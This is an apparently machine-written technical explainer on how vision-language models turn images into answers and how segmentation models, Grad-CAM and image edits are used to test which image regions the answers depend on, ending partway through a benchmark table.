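# Segmentation models and Grad-CAM as tools for locating the image evidence used by vision-language models

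## How a vision-language model turns an image into an answer

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and generates text. Papers also call these models multimodal large language models (multimodal LLMs or MLLMs) or large vision-language models (LVLMs). People use them to caption photographs, read documents, answer questions about charts and medical scans, and guide robots. It is often unclear which part of the image, if any, produced a given answer. Detection and segmentation models help to find out by marking where objects are, and attribution maps such as Grad-CAM help by giving each place in the image a score meant to show how much it contributed to the output.

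Suppose a VLM is shown a photograph of a baseball batter at the plate, asked "What is he holding?", and answers "a bat". It may have used the pixels of the bat, or it may have relied on the uniform and the stadium, because a man dressed like that in a place like that is usually holding a bat. The word "holding" also helps by restricting the answer to things that fit in a hand. Had the question been "What is the batter holding?", the model would have needed little from the photograph. The answer is the same in each case, so it doesn't show which evidence the model used.

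*ReactBench* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests separately for answering from the scene and answering from memory. Answering from the scene reflects co-occurrence bias, the tendency to infer one thing from others that usually appear with it. One test erases the wheels from under a skateboard and asks about them. With plain prompting, the Qwen and InternVL models tested answered between 38.6% and 64.5% of such questions correctly. Answering from memory reflects a language prior, which here means what the model would answer from memorised knowledge and the wording of the question, without using the image. The benchmark tests expectations such as "squirrels have soft grey fur" by giving a squirrel spiky quills. A model that infers "a bat" from the stadium is not relying on a language prior in this sense, because it does use the photograph, though not the part a person would point to.

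### Why anyone asks

The obvious reason to locate the image evidence a VLM used is that VLMs give wrong answers. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed one essential part from the object in each of 452 photographs, such as the spout of a kettle or the handlebar of a bicycle, and asked nine VLMs released in 2026 whether the part was visible. The models were right 94% to 100% of the time on the original photographs, so their errors on the edited ones can't be explained by an inability to identify the parts. On the edited photographs, they correctly answered "not visible" only 40% to 70% of the time, compared with 98% for human annotators. These errors could come from a learned association between kettles and spouts, or from misreading the place where the spout was, and the results don't distinguish between the two.

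A correct answer can also mislead, because the model may have guessed it without using the image. Standard accuracy "does not separate the two ways a model can be right" (*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, 2026). In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models from late 2025 on six widely used benchmarks without the images or videos, and the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. Luck explains some of this, because blind guessing on multiple-choice questions scores above zero. It does not explain all of it, because accuracy dropped when Asadi and colleagues told a model that there was no image and asked it to guess.

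This matters most in medicine. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat the leading VLMs and scored more than 10% above radiologists on average, so a high score on that test doesn't show that a model can read an X-ray. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) used 175 questions that clinicians agreed require the image. Without it, models still scored well above the 20% expected by chance, except GPT-4o, which scored 3.4% because it usually refused to answer. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), ten base models answered as if they had valid evidence on 45% to 88% of blank or unrelated scans. Two-stage training cut that to between 3% and 18%, but also made the models refuse to answer on some valid scans.

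### From pixels to visual tokens

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a typical VLM into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them. The encoder's input is a grid of pixels, each represented by three numbers for red, green and blue. Most encoders first cut the grid into square patches. In most versions of Gemma 4, an open model family (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, Gemma Team, 2026), a patch is 16 pixels on a side, so it holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers.

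The encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers where each can be updated with information from all the others. It then merges neighbouring vectors. The Gemma Team gives an example in which an image of 96 × 192 pixels yields 6 × 12 = 72 patches, and averaging over blocks of 3 × 3 leaves 8 vectors. A projection, a small learned conversion, gives each vector the length that the language model requires. Each resulting vector is called a visual token and represents one patch of the image or one merged block of patches.

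| Model | Patch side, in pixels | Patches per visual token | Image area per visual token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, versions with an encoder | 16 | 3 × 3 | 48 × 48 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 48 | 1 | 48 × 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 14 | 2 × 2 | 28 × 28 |
| Qwen3-VL | 16 | 2 × 2 | 32 × 32 |

Qwen3-VL turns an 896 × 896-pixel image into 784 visual tokens, according to the formula in *VTCBench* (2025). If the batter's photograph is that size, a diagonal bat 400 pixels long and 30 pixels thick would touch about thirty of those tokens.

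Those thirty tokens can also hold information about the stadium, and a token over the grass can hold information about the bat. Each visual token matches a location, but it may also carry context that the encoder picked up elsewhere in the image (*ConvCue*, 2026). *ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) measured this effect by keeping one 32 × 32 patch fixed, cropping away more and more of its surroundings, and comparing its token with the original by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. With only a 2 × 2 block of tokens left, the similarity had fallen to 0.389, not far above the 0.264 found between unrelated tokens. In a map of token scores, a high score may therefore reflect information from outside the token's own patch.

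Tokens also lose detail. In another example from the same paper, the original pixels show four white stripes on a shoe, but the stripes fall within two visual tokens and the model counts three. After a fourfold enlargement, the stripes spread over eight tokens and the model counts four.

Not every VLM follows this plan. Gemma 4 12B has no vision encoder. A single matrix multiplication converts raw patches into visual tokens, and the early and middle layers of the language model do the encoder's work, according to *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026). Qwen3-VL keeps its encoder but also adds features from three depths of it to the first three layers of the language model (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*). Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, one of eleven open models compared in *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026), puts no visual tokens in the text sequence, and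 its language model receives image information through separate connections. These differences matter because a map computed from one layer of the model has to use a layer that the image evidence passes through.

### From visual tokens to a word

In the common design the language model receives one long sequence: the visual tokens, and the text tokens of the question (a text token is a word or a piece of one). Each token has a position in the sequence and a vector at that position. A layer is one round of updates to all these vectors. Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, and each layer contains 32 attention heads, by the account in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026). An attention head is a small component that, for each position, weighs the positions up to that point and copies over a mixture of what they hold. It is how information about the bat can get from a visual token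 to the place where the answer forms. The layer also has a feed-forward network, which transforms each vector on its own. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update as a sum:

vector after the layer = vector before it + attention's contribution + feed-forward contribution

Because each layer only adds to the model's internal representation, researchers can examine what a particular head contributed. Vankadaru and DuTell found that in all eleven of their models, evidence about the decisive object reaches the answer position between 53% and 74% of the way through the layers. They also found that in most of the models, a small set of heads, mostly later ones, writes this evidence into the answer.

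After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary, about 262,000 in Gemma 4. This gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of those results.

| Next word | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
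|---|---|---|---|
| bat | 5 | 0.867 | −0.14 |
| glove | 3 | 0.117 | −2.14 |
| ball | 1 | 0.016 | −4.14 |

The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability. "Bat" leads "glove" by 2 in both columns. The gap between two answers is always the same in logits and log-probabilities, because each log-probability is the logit minus an amount that is the same for every answer. Adding 10 to every logit would not change any probability. A single logit therefore means little without the others, so Vankadaru and DuTell subtract the logit of the answer that the prior supports from the logit of the answer that the image supports.

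The model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the image, the question and the tokens before it; in log-probabilities, the product becomes a sum. Some tokens depend on the image more than others. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) completely blurred a picture and looked at an answer that named Leonardo da Vinci as its painter. The probabilities of "ardo", "da" and "inci" barely changed, because the text before them already determined what came next. In the answer "a bat", the probability of "a" would probably also change little, so an explanation of where the answer came from should be about "bat".

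A gradient is the rate at which one number changes when another changes slightly. If the gradient of the "bat" logit with respect to some number in a visual token is 0.3, then raising that number by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.003. The software that trains neural networks can compute such gradients for every pixel and every internal value in one backward pass through the model, which takes little compute. Because gradients describe only the effects of small changes, estimates based on them can be wrong for large changes, such as removing the bat from the image.

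### Boxes, masks and overlap

A box is a rectangle around an object, and a mask is the exact set of pixels that belong to it. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how closely two regions match. It is the area they share divided by the total area they cover together, so it is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that do not overlap.

Suppose the correct box around an upright bat is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and a detector returns a box of the same size, 10 pixels too far right and 20 too low. The boxes share 30 × 80 = 2,400 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 2,400 = 5,600. Their intersection over union (IoU) is 2,400 / 5,600, or about 0.43, which is lower than most people would guess by eye.

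A box locates a bat much less precisely than a mask does. A bat held diagonally might fill 1,500 pixels of a 100 × 100 box, so even a perfect box has an IoU of only 0.15 with the bat's mask, and most of the box is jersey and grass. Transferring the mask to the token grid also loses precision. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) transfers masks from a 336 × 336 image to a grid of 24 × 24 tokens by selecting every token that the mask touches. An upright bat 6 pixels thick and 84 long fills 504 pixels of the image, but the tokens it touches cover at least 1,176.

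A model can name an object correctly but fail to locate it. *Discriminative Perception via Anchored Description for Reasoning Segmentation* (2026) includes an example in which a model must mark the object a batter is using to hit the ball in a photograph. The baseline model correctly identifies the baseball bat in its written reasoning, but its mask has an IoU of 0.00 with the correct mask. The improved model's mask reaches 0.90.

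### What the tools can be asked

Detection and segmentation models, such as the Segment Anything Model (SAM), locate objects in the photograph and return boxes and masks for the bat, the helmet or the crowd. Their output describes the photograph and does not depend on what the VLM answered or whether it was asked anything.

Gradient-based methods such as Grad-CAM work back from a chosen output, such as the logit of "bat", to the places in the image that the output is sensitive to.

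To find out which parts of the photograph affect the answer, the researcher alters one, for instance by erasing the bat and filling the gap with background, and asks the model the same question again.

Segmentation, Grad-CAM and removing an object from the image can give conflicting results. A segmenter can outline the bat perfectly while the Grad-CAM map is brightest on the jersey, and the model may still answer "a bat" after the bat is removed. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) similarly groups explanation methods into those that capture correlations, those that observe the effects of an active change, and those that simulate alternative inputs. The map's location also doesn't reliably show whether an answer is correct. When Xing and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 counting questions, the map sometimes fell on the right objects though the count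 was wrong, and sometimes fell somewhere irrelevant though the count was right.

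## What it means to rely on an image region

A model relies on a region of an image if changing that region would change the model's output. To test this, a researcher has to decide what to put in the region's place, whether to leave the rest of the image visible, and whether a lower probability for the same answer counts as a change. A claim such as "the model used the bat" can be true or false depending on these decisions.

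The phrase can also stand for any of four separate claims.

| Claim | Meaning for the bat | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The photograph shows a bat | A person or a segmenter finds it |
| Encoded | The model's internal vectors hold information about the bat | A small classifier can read it from those vectors |
| Necessary | Without the bat, the answer changes | Hide only the bat |
| Sufficient | The bat alone produces the answer | Hide everything else |

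A model can encode evidence from an image that has little effect on its answer. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) used pairs of images, such as an ostrich with two legs and an edited copy with three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of 197 originals, and in 131 of those cases it gave the same number, now wrong, for the edited copy. The team then trained probes, small classifiers that predict the count from the model's internal vectors. In 49.8% of the cases where the model answered with the familiar number, a probe at an intermediate layer gave the true number a probability above 50%.

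A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the team also copied the vector at the final position from the edited image's run into the original's run, one layer at a time. Up to the middle layers, this barely changed the answer. In the last layers, it shifted the gap between the two numbers' logits by about 0.3 towards the true count, as much as editing the image did on average.

### Necessary and sufficient regions

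Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, give exact definitions for image classifiers, and these carry over to a VLM's answer. Let V be all the pixels of the image, S a region, and f(S) the answer when only S is visible and a mask covers the rest. Then:

- S is sufficient if f(S) = f(V).
- S is necessary if f(V without S) ≠ f(V).

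Kelly and Chockler also require S to be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it is sufficient. Otherwise the whole image would always qualify. If the model gives the same answer to a fully masked image, the minimal sufficient region is empty.

A region that is sufficient for a model's output may stop being sufficient when more of the image becomes visible. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a small set of pixels is enough for a classifier to output "ladybug", as it does for the whole photograph. With a few more pixels from the same photograph, the output becomes "adolescent newt". A region can also be sufficient for the answer without preserving the model's confidence. In another of their examples, a very small region yields "wash basin" with a confidence of 0.04, against 0.6 for the whole image. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) applies a stricter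 rule that requires the region to keep at least 90% of the original score while the rest of the image is blurred.

*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) turns both ideas into scores for models that generate text. The sufficiency score of a single answer word is its probability when only S is visible. The necessity score is 1 minus the word's probability when everything except S is visible. The method looks for regions that make the sum of the two scores large.

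### Hard cases

The table gives invented probabilities for the batter's photograph under three kinds of dependence. In the redundant-clue and shortcut cases, the answer is "bat" and the other clue is the stadium context. In the conjunction case, the question is whether the bat is the same colour as the batter's helmet, so the other clue is the helmet.

| What is visible | Redundant clues | Conjunction | Background shortcut |
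|---|---|---|---|
| Both clues | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the bat | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Only the other clue | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

When the clues are redundant, hiding only the bat or only the stadium doesn't change the probability of the answer, because the other clue still supports it. Hiding both lowers the probability by 0.8. Each clue is sufficient, so neither is necessary, but the model needs at least one of them. Someone who hides only one object at a time would conclude that the model used no part of the photograph. A gradient can fail in the same way, because the probability may be flat around the intact image.

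Philosophers know this as a problem for the "but-for" test of causation, which asks whether the outcome would have happened without the supposed cause. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, describe two arsonists who each drop a match in a forest so dry that one match would burn it down. Under the but-for test, neither match is a cause, because the other would have burned the forest anyway. Under the definition that Chockler and Halpern use, the two matches together are the cause, because the forest would survive only if neither were dropped. Kelly and Chockler add the convention that a part of a cause is itself a cause, so each match counts as one.

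Photographs probably often contain several sets of features that are each enough to support the same label. A classifier might label a picture "cat" from the ears and nose, from the tail and hind paws, or from the front paws and fur. Chockler and Halpern accept each of these as an explanation, and note that most tools return only one. If a tool highlights the ears, the tail might also have been enough.

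Testing every combination of regions is sure to find redundant clues, but 20 regions have more than a million combinations. Chen and colleagues instead add one region at a time, always choosing the one that raises the combined score most, which takes 210 runs for 20 regions. With the numbers above, their score is 0.2 for no region, 1.0 for the bat alone and 1.8 for the bat and stadium together. Each clue adds 0.8, so the search would credit both. Shapley values, which average a region's effect over combinations, would split the total effect of 0.8 equally.

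A conjunction, in which each clue is necessary and neither is sufficient, reverses the pattern. Hiding either the bat or the helmet causes a drop of 0.4, and hiding both also causes a drop of only 0.4, although the separate drops add up to 0.8. With redundant clues, the separate drops added up to 0 and the joint drop was 0.8. The effects of single removals are therefore not shares of a total. Showing one clue at a time has the opposite fault, because it finds no effect in the conjunction and counts the redundant evidence twice.

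In the shortcut case, the model answers from the stadium alone, so hiding the bat leaves the probability at 0.9. The probability also stays at 0.9 when the bat and stadium are redundant clues, so telling the two cases apart requires showing the model the bat without the stadium. ReactBench's test, which erases the wheels from under a skateboard, has the same ambiguity. If a model still reports wheels, the rest of the scene is sufficient for its answer, but the model may also use the wheels when they are visible.

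S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, tested for such dependence inside the models. They corrupted an image, restored one internal vector at a time from the run on the original image, and measured how much of the lost score each restoration recovered. If models relied mainly on the object in question, the vectors with the largest effect should correspond to image patches inside its bounding box. In CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, the correlation between a vector's effect and its patch's overlap with the box was only 0.062. In six larger VLMs, it ranged from about −0.02 to 0.09.

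This is good evidence that influence is spread out, but weaker evidence that the models rely on the background. In one of their examples, a vector recovered 72% of the lost score although its patch had an IoU of only 0.049 with the box. But a patch wholly inside a box twenty times its size would have about the same IoU. A vector outside the box can also carry information about the object.

Evidence for an absence is harder still to locate. If a model correctly answers "no" to "Is there a tumour in this scan?", hiding any one region will usually leave the answer unchanged. Changing it requires adding a tumour. Chockler and Halpern point out that a tumour could be anywhere in the brain, so all pixels matter equally and there is no obvious way to rank them. Existing tools for explaining classifiers start by ranking pixels, and none of them could explain an absence. Chockler and Halpern suggest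 an explanation that covers the most likely tumour sites, or a "net" of healthy pixels spaced more closely than the width of the smallest tumour. Some absences are easier to explain because the missing object has an expected place. When a kettle has lost its spout, the evidence is where the spout should be, and restoring the spout in the image tests whether the model uses that region.

### Whether the image matters at all

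Before asking which region produced an answer, it makes sense to check that the image contributed anything. Xing and colleagues compare the probability of the same answer *a* to question *Q* under the real image *I* and under a fully blurred copy *Ĩ*:

LLR = log P(a | I, Q) − log P(a | Ĩ, Q)

A log-likelihood ratio measures how much more probable an answer is with the real photograph than with a blurred one. If "bat" has a probability of 0.9 with the real photograph and 0.1 with the blurred one, the ratio is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If the probability with the blurred photograph is still 0.8, the ratio is only about 0.12. For an answer of several tokens, the ratio is the sum of the ratios for each token. The individual token ratios also help in choosing which words of the answer to explain.

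Xing and colleagues applied the test to three VLMs on three benchmarks meant to require the image. The last column is the remainder.

| Model and benchmark | Probability fell by less than 30% | Fell by 30–70% | Fell by more than 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, CV-Bench | 8.9% of samples | 18.5% | 72.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5, MMStar | 7.5% | 10.4% | 82.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5, MMVP | 25.3% | 16.3% | 58.4% |
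| LLaVA-OneVision, CV-Bench | 13.6% | 20.2% | 66.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, MMStar | 4.7% | 5.7% | 89.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, MMVP | 16.3% | 15.0% | 68.7% |
| Cambrian, CV-Bench | 1.1% | 2.3% | 96.6% |
| Cambrian, MMStar | 4.2% | 5.0% | 90.8% |
| Cambrian, MMVP | 3.3% | 7.3% | 89.4% |

Most answers depended heavily on the image. The most notable exception was LLaVA-1.5 on MMVP, a set of 300 questions about images that CLIP confuses with one another. A quarter of its answers lost less than 30% of their probability when the image was blurred. Comparisons between models need care because small losses compound over a long answer. If ten tokens each lose 10% of their probability, the whole answer loses 65% of its probability.

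An attribution map can look the same whether or not the image mattered to the answer, because software usually divides a map by its own maximum before colouring it. If the bat scores 0.8 and the jersey 0.4, they become 1.0 and 0.5, but so do scores of 0.002 and 0.001. The colours only rank places within one image. For this reason, Xing and colleagues drew maps only for samples where every model's answer clearly depended on the image, which left 35% of MMVP, 47% of MMStar and 34% of CV-Bench.

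A low ratio doesn't prove that the image was irrelevant, though. Chen and colleagues object that a word's probability can rise and then fall as more of the image becomes visible. Suppose "bat" has a probability of 0.5 without the image, 0.9 with only the bat visible, 0.7 once the crowd is added, and 0.5 with the whole photograph, where a second player is holding a glove. The probability is the same with the full image as with no image, so the ratio is 0, even though parts of the image had a large effect. Chen and colleagues reveal the regions in order of importance and add up how far the probability is above its lowest value at each step. Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.6. It grows with the number of steps, so it can only be compared between images cut into the same number of regions.

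In their study of visual ignorance, Zhou and colleagues also used intermediate steps, blurring images at seven increasing levels. They counted an answer as unchanged only if it stayed the same at every level. On RePOPE, a set of questions about whether objects are present, about half of the answers stayed the same through the strongest blur, which hides all outlines. More than 90% of those answers were correct. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions would match the original answer at all seven levels less than 1% of the time, but a model that defaults to "no" when images are blurred would keep all of its original "no" answers.

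### Answers without the image

The question and the image can also be redundant clues. If a model answers correctly without the image, the question is sufficient, but the model may still have used the image when it had one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) treats the comparison of answers with and without the image as a behavioural proxy, because nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the image produced it.

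Asadi and colleagues tried to clean up three benchmarks by removing every question that any of three leading models had answered correctly without the image, which left 23% to 26% of each. On what remained of MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy with the images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Because the filter keeps questions where the prior misleads, the low score doesn't measure how well the model interprets images in general.

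A better test swaps the image for another one. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. One system, a medical language model that received only the question, scored 55.3%, ahead of two of the five VLMs. It scored 91.8% on the 452 questions where the finding was always present, but answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%. On the questions that required the X-ray, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on "yes" and "no" cases) was 53.0%, close to the 50% that a constant answer would score. The three VLMs that used the image scored 57.4% to 63.4%.

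To find out which systems used the image, Lotfinia and colleagues replaced each X-ray with another patient's, once choosing a patient with the opposite label for the finding and once a patient with the same label. They also covered the region a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. As a control, they covered a region of the same size elsewhere, usually the mirror image of the marked one. The table gives the share of originally correct answers that changed.

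| VLM | Opposite-label swap | Same-label swap | Marked region covered | Control region covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% | too few answers | too few answers |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to everything. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the new X-ray had the same label as when it had the opposite one, so they depended on the image but did not track the finding. The other three models' answers did track the label, though these models kept about half of their correct answers when the new X-ray contradicted them. Even their results don't show that they used the finding itself, because patients with a finding may also have more tubes and devices in their X-rays.

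Removing the image would have given a misleading result. When Lotfinia and colleagues showed the three image-using VLMs random noise or a photograph of a cat, the models answered "no" whenever they gave an answer about whether a finding was present. They therefore lost every correct "yes" but kept every correct "no" on the questions they still answered. Accuracy in such a test depends on the model's default answer and on how many questions have "no" as the right answer.

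A region can be the best evidence for a finding without being necessary. Covering the marked region changed a minority of the models' answers, but this doesn't show that the models mostly look elsewhere. When two radiologists took the same test, covering the region changed only 38.4% and 13.3% of their correct answers. Their instructions were to judge from the rest of the image when a rectangle covered what they needed, and some findings, such as fluid in both lungs, extend beyond any one box. The comparison with a control region also matters, because for Qwen3-VL-32B, covering the marked region changed only 4 percentage points more answers than covering the control.

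In *Do Clinical VLMs Need Dense Visual Tokens?*, Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout tested how much spatial detail a model needs to write a full report, which might seem to require more than answering a yes-or-no question. They used their own version of LLaVA-Rad, which writes chest X-ray reports. Averaging all 1,369 visual tokens into one preserved its baseline performance, and averaging only 14 randomly chosen tokens worked almost as well. They conclude that the model mainly uses a coarse summary of the image. That seems right about its use of location, but each token can hold information from the whole image, so 14 tokens, about 1% of the total, may contain much more than 1% of the evidence.

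A model's own explanation is not a reliable guide to what it used, either. In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) added misleading or helpful cues to the text or the image of chest X-ray questions and examined the written reasoning of six VLMs. Text cues shifted the explanations more than visual cues did, and a model that mentioned a cue had not necessarily based its reasoning on the image.

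## Boxes and masks from detection and segmentation models

To hide only the bat, or everything except the bat, researchers need to know which pixels belong to it. Tracing objects by hand is slow. In *SAM 3* (2025), Carion, Gustafson and colleagues found that annotators took nearly four minutes per image to mask every object that matched a food or drink term. Researchers with thousands of images therefore usually use a detector to turn a phrase into a box and a segmenter to turn the box into a mask.

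### From a phrase to a box

Older detectors recognise a fixed list of object types. Grounding DINO, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues introduced in *Grounding DINO* (2023), takes any phrase. Given the batter's photograph and the words "baseball bat", it works as follows:

1. An image encoder turns the photograph into a large set of vectors, typically more than 10,000, and a text encoder turns the phrase into one vector per text token.
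2. Six layers of attention pass information between the two sets, so that a vector over the bat can take in information about the words.
3. The model takes the dot product of every image vector with every text vector, which measures how well they match, and keeps the best match for each image vector. The 900 image vectors with the highest values become starting points for candidate boxes.
4. Six more layers update the candidates with information from the image and the text, and adjust the position and size of their boxes.
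5. A last set of dot products scores each box against the words. Software discards the boxes that score below a threshold.

Suppose the bat in the batter's hands scores 0.6, a spare bat on the grass 0.3 and a fence rail 0.1. A threshold of 0.2 leaves two boxes, and a threshold of 0.5 leaves one. For phrases that describe a single object, Liu and colleagues instead took the box with the highest score. This always returns a box, even if the photograph contains no bat.

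Short names work better than descriptions as prompts. RefCOCO is a dataset of phrases that each single out one object in a photograph. On it, the smaller version of Grounding DINO chose the right object 50.4% of the time before training on such phrases and 89.2% after fine-tuning on them. "Baseball bat" is therefore a safer prompt than "the bat the man on the left is holding". Liu and colleagues also found that the model sometimes detects objects that are not there.

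### From a box or a click to a mask

*Segment Anything* (2023) introduced SAM, which takes a point, a box or a rough mask and returns a precise mask. Its training set, built for the paper, has 1.1 billion masks on 11 million images. The masks have no class labels, so SAM learned to outline objects but not to identify them.

SAM has three parts. The image encoder runs once per photograph and produces a grid of vectors. The prompt encoder turns a click or a box into vectors that hold its position and type. The mask decoder updates the prompt vectors and image vectors using information from each other, then computes the probability that each location belongs to the object. Once the image is encoded, the other two parts take about 50 milliseconds in a web browser, so a user can quickly try many prompts on the same photograph.

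A click on the batter's jersey could mean the printed number, the jersey or the whole player. A model with a single output would blend these into a mask that fits none of them. SAM returns three masks, which are usually enough to cover the whole, the part and the part of a part. During training, only the best of the three counts towards the error, so SAM isn't penalised for also predicting masks for the other readings. SAM also estimates each mask's IoU with the true outline. These estimates rank the masks by quality, so software that automatically takes the highest-ranked mask may erase the jersey when the researcher wanted to erase the player.

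A box removes much of the ambiguity about what SAM should segment. If Grounding DINO puts a box around a diagonal bat, SAM should return only the bat and leave out the jersey and grass that fill most of the box. But SAM can miss fine structures and add small disconnected pieces. If the mask misses the end of the handle, that part stays visible when the rest of the bat is removed, and it may be enough for the VLM to answer "a bat".

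*SAM 2* (2024) extended the method to video by adding a memory. According to *SAM 2++* (2025), the model stores information about earlier frames and their masks and combines it with the current frame before decoding. Segmentation of still images also improved. Across 37 datasets, Carion and colleagues measured an average IoU after one click of 58.5% for SAM and 66.4% for SAM 2.1, an updated version of SAM 2.

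### Prompting by concept

SAM 3 takes a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and returns a separate mask for every object that matches. It can also start from an example, so a box around one dog gives masks for all the dogs in the picture. On single clicks it is no better than SAM 2.1, with an average IoU of 66.1%. The larger change is that the model must determine whether a phrase applies to an object, whereas a person who clicks has already chosen the object. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) describes this as a shift from spatial interaction to semantic inference.

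SAM 3 uses two scores to make this decision. The presence token estimates the probability that the concept appears anywhere in the image. Each candidate object also gets a score for how well it matches, assuming the concept is present. The final score is the product of the two. If the bat's match score is 0.9 and the presence score is 0.95, the final score is about 0.86, above the usual threshold of 0.5. If the presence score is only 0.3, the final score is 0.27 and SAM 3 returns nothing, however good the candidate mask was.

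To improve the presence score, Carion and colleagues trained SAM 3 on "hard negatives", phrases for absent objects for which an earlier version had wrongly produced masks. In one comparison, adding thirty of these phrases per image raised the correlation between predicted and actual presence from 0.44 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. The finished model reaches 0.82, compared with 0.94 for people. The main score on their benchmark multiplies this correlation by a measure of mask quality. SAM 3 scores 54 out of 100, compared with 73 for people.

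The latest release appears to be Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026), a direct replacement for SAM 3. It tracks up to 16 objects in one pass, which doubles the speed on videos with a moderate number of objects.

Neither version supports phrases such as "the second to last book from the right on the top shelf". For these, Carion and colleagues had a VLM choose simple noun phrases, inspect the masks that SAM 3 returned and try again. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the VLM, the system scored 77.0 on the validation set of ReasonSeg, a benchmark of indirect descriptions, compared with 65.0 for the best earlier result. But a researcher shouldn't use the VLM under study to choose the phrases. If that model turns "the thing he is holding" into "bat", the mask will reflect the answer that the researcher wants to explain.

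### What a mask establishes

A mask is a second model's estimate of where something is. SAM returns the same mask whatever the VLM answered, so the mask can't show that the VLM used the bat. It does specify which pixels count as the bat, so a researcher can erase them to test whether the answer depends on it.

A missing mask is equally weak evidence that the object is absent from the image. Carion and colleagues fine-tuned VLMs from the Llama 3.2 family to check SAM 3's output. Replacing SAM 3's presence score with the judgements of one of these VLMs raised the benchmark score from 54.0 to 61.2. If a VLM reports a bat and SAM 3 finds none, the VLM may be correct.

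### Evidence without an outline

Some questions depend on a relation between objects. "Is he holding the bat?" depends on the bat, the hands and the contact between them. A segmenter can mask the bat and the hands, but the masks don't establish that he is gripping the bat. Erasing the bat would remove both the object and the relation. To test the relation alone, a researcher would have to keep the bat and the hands in the image but separate them, for instance by moving the bat to the grass.

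Texture and material are difficult for a different reason. If an edit turns a wooden bat into an aluminium one of the same shape, the correct mask stays the same. The mask shows where the evidence about the material is, but comparing the masks from before and after the edit would not reveal the change.

Counting suits SAM 3 better, because it masks each object separately. On CountBench, a set of counting questions, it gave the right number 93.8% of the time, compared with 92.4% for the VLMs Gemini 2.5 Pro and Molmo-72B. The number of masks can therefore be used to check a VLM's count. However, the masks cover only part of the evidence for an answer such as "three players", which also depends on the absence of a fourth player.

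The wording of the prompt matters when segmenting parts of objects. A mask of a kettle doesn't show whether the kettle has a spout. If the prompt is "fish", adding an example box around a tail won't make SAM 3 segment only the tail, so the user has to ask for the tail by name. Even the edges of whole objects can be disputed. Carion and colleagues give the example of a mirror, which may or may not include the frame. They collected masks from three annotators for each phrase and compared SAM 3's output with the mask that matched it best. If a researcher erases only the glass and the VLM still answers "a mirror", this doesn't show that it ignored the image, because the frame is still visible.

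When a segmenter detects no bat, it returns nothing. The image may contain no bat, the model may have missed it, or the bat's score may have fallen just below the threshold. With an empty result, the researcher also has no region to alter.

### Swapping the object

Researchers often test VLMs on images that contradict common knowledge, and a segmenter may be affected by the same expectations as the VLM. Li, Juvekar and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning*, built HalluSegBench to test whether models still mask an object after an edit has replaced it. In each of its 3,673 image pairs, an image generator has replaced one object with a similar one, such as a blue bus with a yellow taxi. The edit is meant to leave the rest of the scene unchanged. The models receive the phrases for both objects with both images.

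| Phrase | Original image, with the bus | Edited image, with the taxi |
|---|---|---|
| "blue bus" | Should mask the bus | Should return nothing |
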